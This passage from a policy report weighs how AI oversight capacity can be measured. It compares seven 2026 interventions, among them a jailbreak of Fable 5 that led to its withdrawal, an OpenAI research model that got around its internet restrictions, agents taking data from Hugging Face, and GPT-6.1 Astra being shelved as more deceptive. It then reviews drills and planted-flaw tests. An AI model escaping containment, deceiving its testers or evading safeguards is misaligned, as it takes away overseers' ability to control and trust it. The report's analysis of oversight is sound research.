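AI also has too few cases to test whether capacity measures predict performance. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, and in a sample of that size a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.40 to be statistically significant. The correlation between the GHS Index and adjusted deaths would fall just short of that. The countries are also not independent, because a faulty model released in one is soon used in the others. Bank supervision can be tested on thousands of small banks, whose outcomes are closer to independent.

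About a dozen developers have published a frontier safety framework, too few for a randomised trial to detect even a large effect of inspections. Suppose inspections cut the share of companies that have a serious incident in a given year from half to a quarter, a far larger effect than in California. A trial would need nearly 60 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The speed of change in AI is another problem. A workplace inspector can use much the same knowledge of machinery and falls for years, and examiners from other districts could read a Texan thrift's accounts when they arrived, but an AI tester's methods may be out of date within months. The 2019 and 2021 editions of the GHS Index predicted adjusted deaths about equally well, but a 2024 score for AI testing would be a poor guide to how well an institution could test the models of late 2026. The thrifts went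 about two years without proper supervision before help came, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

The thrift case may still be the closest parallel, because the thrifts had a commercial reason to take risks and their supervisor briefly could not monitor them. AI developers have a similar reason to move fast. But the thrifts' examiners had legal powers and a settled idea of what made a loan unsound. The testers at UK AISI and its American counterpart have no such powers over developers. Adding staff to a body that cannot require developers to fix problems might achieve much less than sending examiners to Dallas did.

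Random assignment could still work on a smaller scale. Regulators have been willing to use it more than once. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes another trial by Levine, Toffel and Johnson, of a federal programme that inspects the most hazardous workplaces. An AI overseer could randomly choose which internal deployments or training runs at each company receive an outside review, then compare how many serious faults later come to light in the reviewed and unreviewed cases. A few companies could provide hundreds of cases. Someone would have to search equally hard for faults in both groups to avoid the mistake of the early COVID-19 studies.

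## Which capacities were present when someone intervened on an AI system?

There are no trials of AI oversight like the one in California, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Seven from 2026 have enough public detail to compare. In five, someone withdrew, delayed, paused or repaired a model. In the other two, an institution had some of the usual capacities but, as far as outsiders can tell, changed little.

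### Claude Mythos in the spring

The version of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April could find unknown software flaws and link them into a complete attack by itself, so Anthropic kept it from the public. It first gave access to 12 American technology and finance companies so they could repair their own systems, and then to about 40 more after consulting US security agencies (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026).

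Anthropic worked with US security agencies on the launch, so the government did not have to discover the danger itself. It had difficulty deciding what to do. The Institute for Progress points out that officials had more than a year of warning that models were nearing this level. Even so, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had to call bank chief executives to a hasty meeting, and the cybersecurity agency CISA was still waiting for access weeks later.

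Officials made no known change to the launch. The main safeguard, a restricted list of users, was Anthropic's idea. Later in the spring, the administration approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. At some point the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, reportedly a South Korean one that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic quickly did so without an order. But the additions damaged officials' trust in the company, and by early June the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

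### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government the release date several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. The government learned of it almost by accident on Thursday, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

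On Friday at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 pm. This was less than two days after the government heard about the problem.

The technical assessment is harder to trace. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. CAISSI, then called CAISI, seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer reports that these tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president.

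CAISI apparently had more say in ending the ban. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem. According to the same US official, CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported that the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June because it had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

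Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a different impression of CAISI's view, stating that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the old safeguards were strong overall but had one gap that the first repair did not close. Each account comes from a party with a reason to present the tests favourably, and CAISI's own results are not public.

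### The case for the order and the case against it

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or pull the model. On this account, which Rozenshtein sets out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the export controls were a reluctant last resort. Another source told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had paused access. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

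There is also an argument for acting quickly, however serious Amazon's finding turned out to be. Officials could not know within a day how far the method would work, and the model behind the safeguards hacks better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic could restore access after a few weeks, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

The main argument against the order is that Amazon's method unlocked very little. It got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic later found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable was withdrawn.

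Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outside experts reached a similar one. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders normally ask. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other companies' leading models had the same weakness. An administration official replied that those models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That argument is a reason to worry about Mythos in general, but it does not show that Amazon's method gave anyone access to Mythos's most dangerous abilities.

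Critics also objected to the process. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the threat and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It also warned that the same standard would stop almost every new release, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic had. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, relaying Politico's reporting, senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 pm on Friday and given it 90 minutes. The order looks much more like a last resort if officials had spent a day seeking a voluntary withdrawal than if Anthropic had only that afternoon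 to respond.

Some critics doubted the government's stated motive for the order. The Pentagon had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic for months, and the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on comparable models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that some people attributed the order to that dispute and others to the South Korean company's access. The NSA had wanted controls before Fable's launch, so Amazon's report may have triggered the order but been only part of its cause.

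The order's legal basis was also uncertain. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein considers this a plausible basis for the order. But a person who uses a model over the internet never receives the model itself, so it is far from clear that this use counts as an export. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied the same evening without waiting for a court ruling.

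The order caused problems abroad. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU won an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. It adds that restricting models at release does not slow their development.

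In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. On the public evidence, the new classifier probably did little to reduce the danger, since other models could do the same things. The promise of earlier access may prove more valuable, but an agreement could have secured it without taking two models offline.

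### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that the administration wanted to be sure the model's safeguards were adequate. The officials were not responding to a particular fault.

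OpenAI agreed to a limited preview but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration. This suggests the tests and talks had some effect, though the changes could be anything from a new safeguard to a rewritten usage policy.

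A White House official insisted that the government had not given permission, because none was required. That is formally correct, since the president's executive order of 2 June ruled out compulsory licensing. But the Commerce Department had just forced the best models of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, off the market, and the Center for American Progress argues that the June order turned the voluntary system into licensing in practice. OpenAI may well have cooperated partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. But it had been discussing the release with officials since before the order, so it might have agreed anyway. At the time of the request, Altman told staff that he hoped for a full release a couple of weeks later, and the model was fully released then.

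The government's treatment of the two companies did not closely match the severity of their models' known faults. Forkast points out that the jailbreaks UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 were potentially more serious than the one in Fable. Some difference is understandable, because OpenAI negotiated before its public release and repaired the specific attacks the institute had reported, whereas Anthropic's model was already in public use when the dispute began. But anyone who judged each model's danger by the government's response would probably rank the two in the wrong order.

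### Repairs after British tests

UK AISI had no power to delay GPT-5.6, but it had early access and specialists who could attack the model. According to Penligent, some of the universal jailbreaks these specialists found took only hours to develop and kept working throughout long cyber tasks. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities that the institute reported, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI retests after such fixes.

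This is the clearest link between an overseer's work and a developer's action in any of the seven cases, and the repairs are hard to attribute to politics or bad publicity. The public record does not show how long each repair took.

The repairs did not solve the general problem. UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar attacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it had already found a universal jailbreak in the previous model. Each repair makes an attacker's work harder, but an institute that finds a successful attack in every round of testing has reason to doubt that the model is ready for release. If UK AISI had thought the model was not ready, it could only have advised OpenAI to wait. UK AISI also needs companies' cooperation to find faults, and American companies withheld new models from it for 17 days in the autumn.

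### The EU's questions

The EU AI Office has the most formal power of any public body discussed here but has achieved the least with it so far. It sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Providers whose models pose systemic risks had to answer extra questions, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the providers. The office also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on the models, so it no longer has to rely only on developers to learn of problems.

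By late November the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the main questions: how many incidents took place, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had publicly admitted its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, about four months before news of these questions. Part of that delay was unavoidable because the Commission's AI Office gained its powers only in August. The office's earlier requests may also have included some of the same questions.

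A company that has to explain what it changed after an incident has a reason to change something, even though a request for information is not itself an intervention. Outsiders would not be able to see any such effect. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, have urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding rules depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check these declarations. Otherwise, the office could not tell whether even complete, timely answers were true.

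### OpenAI's decisions to stop

In the last two cases, OpenAI intervened on its own work. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got around its internet restrictions. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

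OpenAI did not need to negotiate access or find a legal basis in either case. Its staff had the model and the test results, and they could shut the model down. Yet on 27 June OpenAI let a cyber test continue after its own security tool raised an alert, and the test's containment failed as a result. OpenAI had the same authority over its own machines in September, but by then a public scandal and an outside investigation had given its managers much more reason to take an alert seriously.

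### Comparing the seven cases

The table shows the capacities available to the institution that intervened or could have done so.

| Case | Staffing | Testing | Incident response | Legal power | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US response to Mythos, spring | small at CAISI | uneven access across agencies | improvised | export controls, not used | one company cut off |
| US order of 12 June | small at CAISI; NSA and others joined in | some, with little influence on the withdrawal | improvised but fast | export controls, on a disputed basis | two models withdrawn for 19 days; new classifier |
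| US request on GPT-5.6 | small at CAISI | CAISI tests before full release | no incident | none used | limited release; "many changes" |
| UK AISI tests of GPT-5.6 | more than 100 technical staff | strong | no incident | none | reported attacks repaired |
| EU information requests | about 40 in the safety unit | limited access to models | new reporting channels | strong | none known |
| OpenAI's September pause | its own specialists | its own monitoring | quick alert; automatic shutdown failed | not needed | training stopped until 1 October |
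| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | its own specialists | its own alignment tests | no incident | not needed | release cancelled |

None of the four capacities was strong in all five successful interventions. UK AISI got repairs made even though it had no legal power. The Commerce Department forced a withdrawal although its own testing centre was small and had little influence. Testing comes closest to being a common factor, but Amazon ran the test that mattered in June.

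In all five cases, someone who had worked directly with the model could also reach a person able and willing to change or stop it. UK AISI's testers could report to OpenAI, and Amazon's chief executive could reach the Treasury secretary. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can intervene on a problem without learning of it and acting. But the connection between tester and decision-maker can be missing even where both are capable. In early June, CAISI had tested the model and its parent department had the power to act, yet the centre's findings seem to have had less influence than a phone call. A national index or a headcount would not have recorded whether testers and decision-makers were connected.

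Willingness also changed faster than capacity. The US government had the same export-control law in April as in June, and CAISI's budget was no larger. But by June the model was on public sale, a large company had complained about it, and officials trusted Anthropic less. OpenAI's different responses in June and September suggest the same thing. Comparing one institution at two dates is more informative than comparing Britain with the EU, because it removes many other differences. The April–June comparison is still imperfect, because Fable was a newer model than the one Anthropic had announced in April.

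### Fast interventions and good ones

A count of interventions would include the June order as a success. It was by far the fastest government action in the table, and Anthropic obeyed it completely. But the count would not show whether the danger justified the order, and it would give the order the same weight as an OpenAI repair that closed a serious gap without interrupting anyone's work.

Judging the quality of an intervention also requires knowing at least whether the problem was real, whether the action dealt with it, and how much else the action disrupted. The British tests do well on all three, although the repairs were narrow. The June order dealt with Amazon's method, but it was very disruptive, and how serious the problem was remained in dispute. The problem behind OpenAI's pause was plainly real, because a model had reached the internet without permission. Outsiders know too little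 about GPT-6.1 Astra's test results to say whether shelving it was necessary.

Not intervening can also be the right decision. In April, Anthropic had already restricted Mythos to a short list of companies, so a US government order might have added little. The government's failure at that time was being unprepared to find out whether it needed to act.

### How much seven cases can prove

The British repairs show that an overseer can change a model without legal power. The June order shows that a government can withdraw a model without giving its technical staff much say, and the US response in April shows that a government can have a legal power and not use it.

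Seven cases are too few to show which capacities make intervention more likely. Suppose a capacity were present in five of the seven cases and had nothing to do with intervention. It would still match the five successful interventions perfectly one time in 21, which barely meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. If one of the five successful interventions lacked the capacity, chance alone would produce a match at least that good more than half the time. The result also depends on how one classifies the cases. If the removal of the telecommunications company counts as an intervention, there are six interventions and one failure, and a perfect match would arise by chance one time in seven.

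Correlations have the same problem. Across seven cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.40 across 24 countries. The 0.75 threshold also assumes that the cases are independent, but OpenAI is involved in five of them and the US administration in three, and the June order probably influenced the response to GPT-5.6.

The sample of known cases is also skewed, because withdrawing a model makes headlines and a minister's failure to act on a worrying report usually doesn't. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but there is no public record of most of any resulting repairs. Much of what is known about the events in June comes from unnamed officials and Anthropic, who disagree even about how much warning the company received.

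Nobody can observe what would have happened without these interventions. Amazon had told Anthropic about its method before the government stepped in, so Anthropic might have blocked the method without an order. But Anthropic considered the finding minor and might have taken longer. OpenAI might have released GPT-5.6 in stages without being asked. If no one ever uses Amazon's method in a serious attack, the order's supporters can credit the new classifier, while its critics can argue that the method was never dangerous.

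## How can capacity be tested instead of counted?

Real interventions are too few and too different from one another to show how good an overseer is. In a test, the organisers create a problem whose right answer they already know, and they can repeat the test until they have enough results to judge the overseer.

| Test | Example for an AI overseer | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
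| Discussion exercise | officials talk through a model's escape around a table | unclear responsibilities, missing powers | whether anyone could carry out the decision |
| Live drill | the overseer has a developer halt a harmless training job | slow steps, faulty equipment, wrong phone numbers | how staff behave when they are not expecting it |
| Unannounced check | an auditor sends in a realistic incident report on a Saturday night | everyday alertness | decisions too disruptive to carry out for a test |
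| Planted flaws | evaluators receive models or reports, some with hidden faults | the share of faults found, and false alarms | whether anyone acts on the findings |

Test results can supply some of the probabilities in the four-step calculation. Planted flaws give an estimate of how often a team assesses a problem correctly, and drills show how often it can carry out a decision. But testing each step separately can miss a breakdown between steps, like the one between CAISSI's testers and the officials who ordered the June withdrawal. At least some tests should therefore run from the first alert to the halt.

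### Undercover tests at US airports

In 2015, undercover testers tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports that screeners failed to stop them in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, and the screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

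Three successes in 70 tests is about 4%. If the tests were a fair sample, the true rate was probably between 1% and 12%. Seventy tests are too few to tell a good checkpoint from a slightly better one, but enough to show that something is badly wrong.

Auditors with no special knowledge or training carried out the 2015 undercover tests of checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), according to testimony to Congress by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (*TSA*, Roth, 2015). They tested eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results. A former head of the TSA had complained in 2013 that undercover testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit, which is a fair objection to some tests but a poor one to those of 2015.

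The department's secretary called in TSA's leaders within 24 hours of seeing the first results, and the agency changed its training, procedures and management. It also opened an academy for screeners. Two years later, a source told Kerley and Cook (2017) that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark" (*TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). The number of tests is not public, but if it was again about 70, the rise in detection from 4% to 20% is too large to put down to chance.

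It is unclear whether screening has improved since then. The inspector general reported on another round of tests in November 2025, which again found serious weaknesses, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, but the failure rate is secret. For checked baggage, Roth reported no improvement between the tests of 2009 and 2014, despite more than $550 million of investment in between. Anyone judging baggage screening by its budget would have expected it to improve.

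### Who runs the test matters

TSA also tests its own screeners, and the results can depend on who runs the test. Staff at each airport run some of the tests, and testers from headquarters run others with the same scenarios. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, compared the two using about 15,600 tests. In all three six-month periods it examined, checkpoint screeners did better when local staff ran the test, and the difference was larger than TSA's limit for reliable results. For checked baggage, the two sets of results were close.

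Some of the local tests were easy for screeners to recognise. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener said staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every locally run test that GAO watched. TSA had been sending the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

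A separate TSA inspection team had better methods. It told the airport's security director only just before starting, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because news of the tests spreads among staff. It also chose airports at random so the results would apply nationally. Since 2018, TSA has judged airport directors partly on how closely their own test results match those from headquarters. This is a clever target because it rewards directors for accurate tests instead of high scores.

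Finding a weakness did not mean that anyone fixed it. The inspection team submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new agency-wide process between 2015 and September 2018, and TSA formally closed one of them, after two years. Three others waited four to seven months before anyone was responsible for them. An AI overseer that tests itself should therefore record both its detection rate and the share of faults it has repaired and successfully retested.

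### Graded exercises at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants in the United States receive a score for their emergency drills. At least every two years, each plant holds a large exercise that federal inspectors observe. Staff have 15 minutes to classify the simulated emergency once the signs are available, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities after declaring it. They must also recommend the right protective measures, such as an evacuation. The score, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission indicator, is the share of these tasks that staff performed correctly and on time over two years. A plant that falls below 90% gets closer attention.

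This indicator, like the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks, has tasks and time limits that participants cannot redefine afterwards. An AI overseer could use the same approach for triage, with one time limit for deciding whether a report describes a serious incident and another for alerting the person who can order a halt.

Plants nearly always score above 90%, so the score hardly distinguishes one from another. It also includes smaller drills that the plants run themselves. Staff usually know when a major exercise will take place, though not the scenario. Serious accidents are so rare that there is little evidence on whether a plant scoring 98% would handle one better than a plant scoring 92%.

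### Simulated attacks on banks

Britain's CBEST scheme tests banks, insurers and other important financial firms. Specialists work out which attackers a firm might plausibly face, and testers then imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests in which 469 tactics succeeded, or about 36 per test. There is no matching figure for failed tactics, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

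The same firms assessed their own ability to collect and use intelligence about attackers, and on average they beat their targets in all four areas. They rated themselves highest on day-to-day operations, which the Bank of England took as a sign of well-established processes for detecting threats. Yet the live tests revealed poorly tuned monitoring, passwords stored in spreadsheets and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling at some firms. The two exercises did not measure exactly the same thing, and an average can hide a few weak firms, but the contrast is still a good reason not to rely on self-assessment.

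Comparing results across years is harder. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) described poor separation between networks as a recurring problem, and it appeared again in both later reports. Weak password practices also persisted. The Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) added that some firms detected the testers and then failed to contain them. But each report pools that year's participants, and attackers' methods change, so a bank tested twice may have improved a great deal without the reports showing it.

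After a test, firms agree a repair plan with their supervisors, and the regulators advise them to check that each repair reduces the risk in practice. One finding from 2023 gives some support to maturity scores. Firms with more mature cybersecurity were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated attackers, though the report has no figures for the difference.

The Netherlands started a similar scheme, TIBER, in February 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) now sets common methods for the European Union. *Threat Intelligence Based Ethical Red teaming (TIBER)*, from the Dutch central bank (DNB), explains that nobody can pass or fail the Dutch tests because the aim is to learn. A member of the DNB team that guides the tests told the insurers' association Verbond van Verzekeraars that the team works in a separate room from DNB's supervisors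 and does not give them the results. The tested institution shares the results with the supervisors itself.

This probably makes banks more honest with the testers, but it also leaves outsiders with no simple way to tell whether Dutch banks have improved in ten years. An AI overseer would have to decide whether it wants honesty or public evidence of improvement more, since people who expect a public grade will be tempted to prepare for the test instead of learning from it.

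### Exercises on AI emergencies

Governments have begun to practice responding to AI emergencies, but fewer than 30% of the countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment met its standard for cross-border exercises. Almost all the exercises with public details are discussions, and none has produced a score.

The most informative table-top exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that the research organisation RAND Europe developed with UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had the state's financial backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released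 an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer end the crisis.

Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on its developer. National agencies did not know which critical systems were most exposed, and international negotiations were too slow to help. Acting against FlowGPT also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Shamir and colleagues list remedies, including agreed thresholds and independent testing, but do not report that any of the three governments has since acted.

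These weaknesses are plausible, and several appeared in the real events of summer 2026. But the exercise tested officials playing roles other than their own. A German official who plays a minister may choose differently from the actual minister, and nobody had to find the legal basis for an order or get a developer to obey it.

RAND has run a longer series of exercises in the United States, in which players advise the president as a simulated committee of the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of one scenario. Repeating a scenario helps separate the effect of the problem from the effect of the people in the room. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a later exercise on biological risks to propose better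 monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, early-warning systems for disease and playbooks for using them. These proposals are meant to build capacity and don't measure how much the government already has.

In spring 2025, the think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full day of scenarios for people from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary and urges governments to prepare immediately for the hardest scenarios.

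The public record of some exercises mainly shows who took part. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes a January 2025 meeting with Fairfax County, Virginia, on AI threats to emergency services, from delayed responses to long shutdowns. It lists the types of participants and the topics they discussed, but gives no measure of how well they would have coped.

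An older American exercise had a clearer follow-up. In 2024, the cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts for a four-hour simulation of an attack on an AI-enabled system, as SecurityWeek reported. According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, the lessons were to go into a playbook for cooperation between government and industry, which CISA published in January 2025. But it would take another exercise to show whether people respond better with the playbook.

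Companies disclose even less. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. Neither has published results. Much of the planning concerns the political reaction and how to educate members of Congress, so it may be weak evidence of whether a company could stop the event itself.

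### Finding 16 planted flaws out of 20

Testing whether a team can find deliberately planted flaws gives the clearest numbers. Suppose an evaluation team receives 20 models or safety reports, each with one hidden flaw, and finds 16 of the flaws. Its detection rate is 80%, but with so few cases, luck may have raised or lowered that figure.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the formula

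(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of flaws and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, this comes to (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or roughly 58% to 92%. The team might miss two flaws in five, or only one in twelve.

| Flaws planted | Flaws found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
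| 200 | 160 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

With only 20 flaws, a small change in the number found is weak evidence that the team's ability has changed. A team whose true detection rate stayed at 80% would, by luck alone, find at least two more flaws than the year before over a quarter of the time. If the team finds 16 flaws one year and 18 the next, its managers may announce that detection has risen from 80% to 90% when the team has not improved.

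The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Twenty copies of one kind of flaw, such as a secret phrase that switches off the safeguards, mostly test whether the team knows that trick. It also matters which four flaws the team missed. If the sample contained four models that had learned to hide dangerous abilities and the team missed all four, a score of 80% would greatly overstate the team's ability.

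Suppose the organisers also include 20 clean models to measure false alarms, and the team wrongly flags two of them. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, with an interval of about 3% to 30%.

Even a 10% false-alarm rate could cause serious trouble in practice, because most models may not have the flaw. If ten of 1,000 models were flawed, the team would correctly flag eight and wrongly flag 99. Only about 7% of its warnings would be right, and officials might soon ignore them. A second, more careful check on the flagged models would help, and the organisers could test that check in the same way.

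### Cost, rehearsal and the wrong scenario

Larger samples take more staff time. If three people need a week to examine each model, 20 models take 60 person-weeks. For a unit of 36 people who each work 45 weeks a year, that is about 4% of their time. A hundred models would take almost a fifth of it, which is hard to justify while real models need examining. The unit could test 20 models a year and combine the results from several years, though its staff and methods would change in the meantime. It could use far more written reports with planted errors, which take much less work, but they test only how well people read evidence.

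Rehearsal and leaks both make an institution look more capable than it is. If everyone knows the date of a drill, the best people may be at their desks for it. That is fine for training, but a measurement should use a randomly chosen shift and new material, and as few people as possible should know about it in advance. The organiser should also come from outside the team being tested. The airport results show how much difference this can make even when both sides follow the same script.

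The hardest objection to testing is that the real event will differ from the scenario tested. GAO found that one of TSA's two testing offices chose its scenarios largely by professional judgment, without using the agency's own assessment of the most likely threats. Better use of such assessments helps only with threats that somebody has imagined. For example, the exercises that Shamir and colleagues published on 1 July 2026 were about criminals misusing a commercial model. Ten days later, agents from one of OpenAI's own tests were taking data from Hugging Face.

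But some lessons carry over from one scenario to another. Governments depended on the developer for information in both the fictional crisis and the real one. An exercise is most likely to help with an unexpected event if it tests what almost any emergency requires, such as reaching the right person at night, getting the logs and stopping a job. Organisers can also add a surprise halfway through, as the European exercise did with its open-weight model.

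### Publishing results without exposing weaknesses

Institutions may keep test results secret to avoid helping attackers or to avoid embarrassment. Too much secrecy can keep a weakness from being fixed. According to CBS News, the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding from the latest airport tests to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after the report, TSA had not formally responded, and the inspector general could not properly discuss the problem with the agency that had to fix it.

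The schemes for banks share more. The British regulators combine the findings from all the firms they tested and describe common weaknesses without naming the firms. DNB's *TIBER-NL Test Summary* calls for a "highly sanitised" account of each test that other institutions can learn from. By contrast, the inspector general's public summary of the 2017 airport tests (DHS OIG, 2017) reports problems with screeners, equipment and procedures and says the office made eight recommendations, but readers cannot tell whether screeners missed a tenth of the weapons or nearly all of them.

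An AI overseer could publish the type of test, who ran it, the number of cases, the detection and false-alarm rates with uncertainty intervals, and the share of faults repaired by the deadline. It would give details of what it missed only to the people who have to fix the problem and to an auditor or parliamentary committee with the right clearance. If even the overall rate would help an attacker, the overseer could wait to publish until a retest shows the repair works, provided it sets a publication deadline in advance.

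Pooling results could make a first round of tests easier to agree on, though with so few testing institutes, it would conceal less than it does in banking. Each institute would learn its own score, and the group would publish the combined one. Because that average could conceal a weak result, each institute's government and legislature would need to see its individual score.
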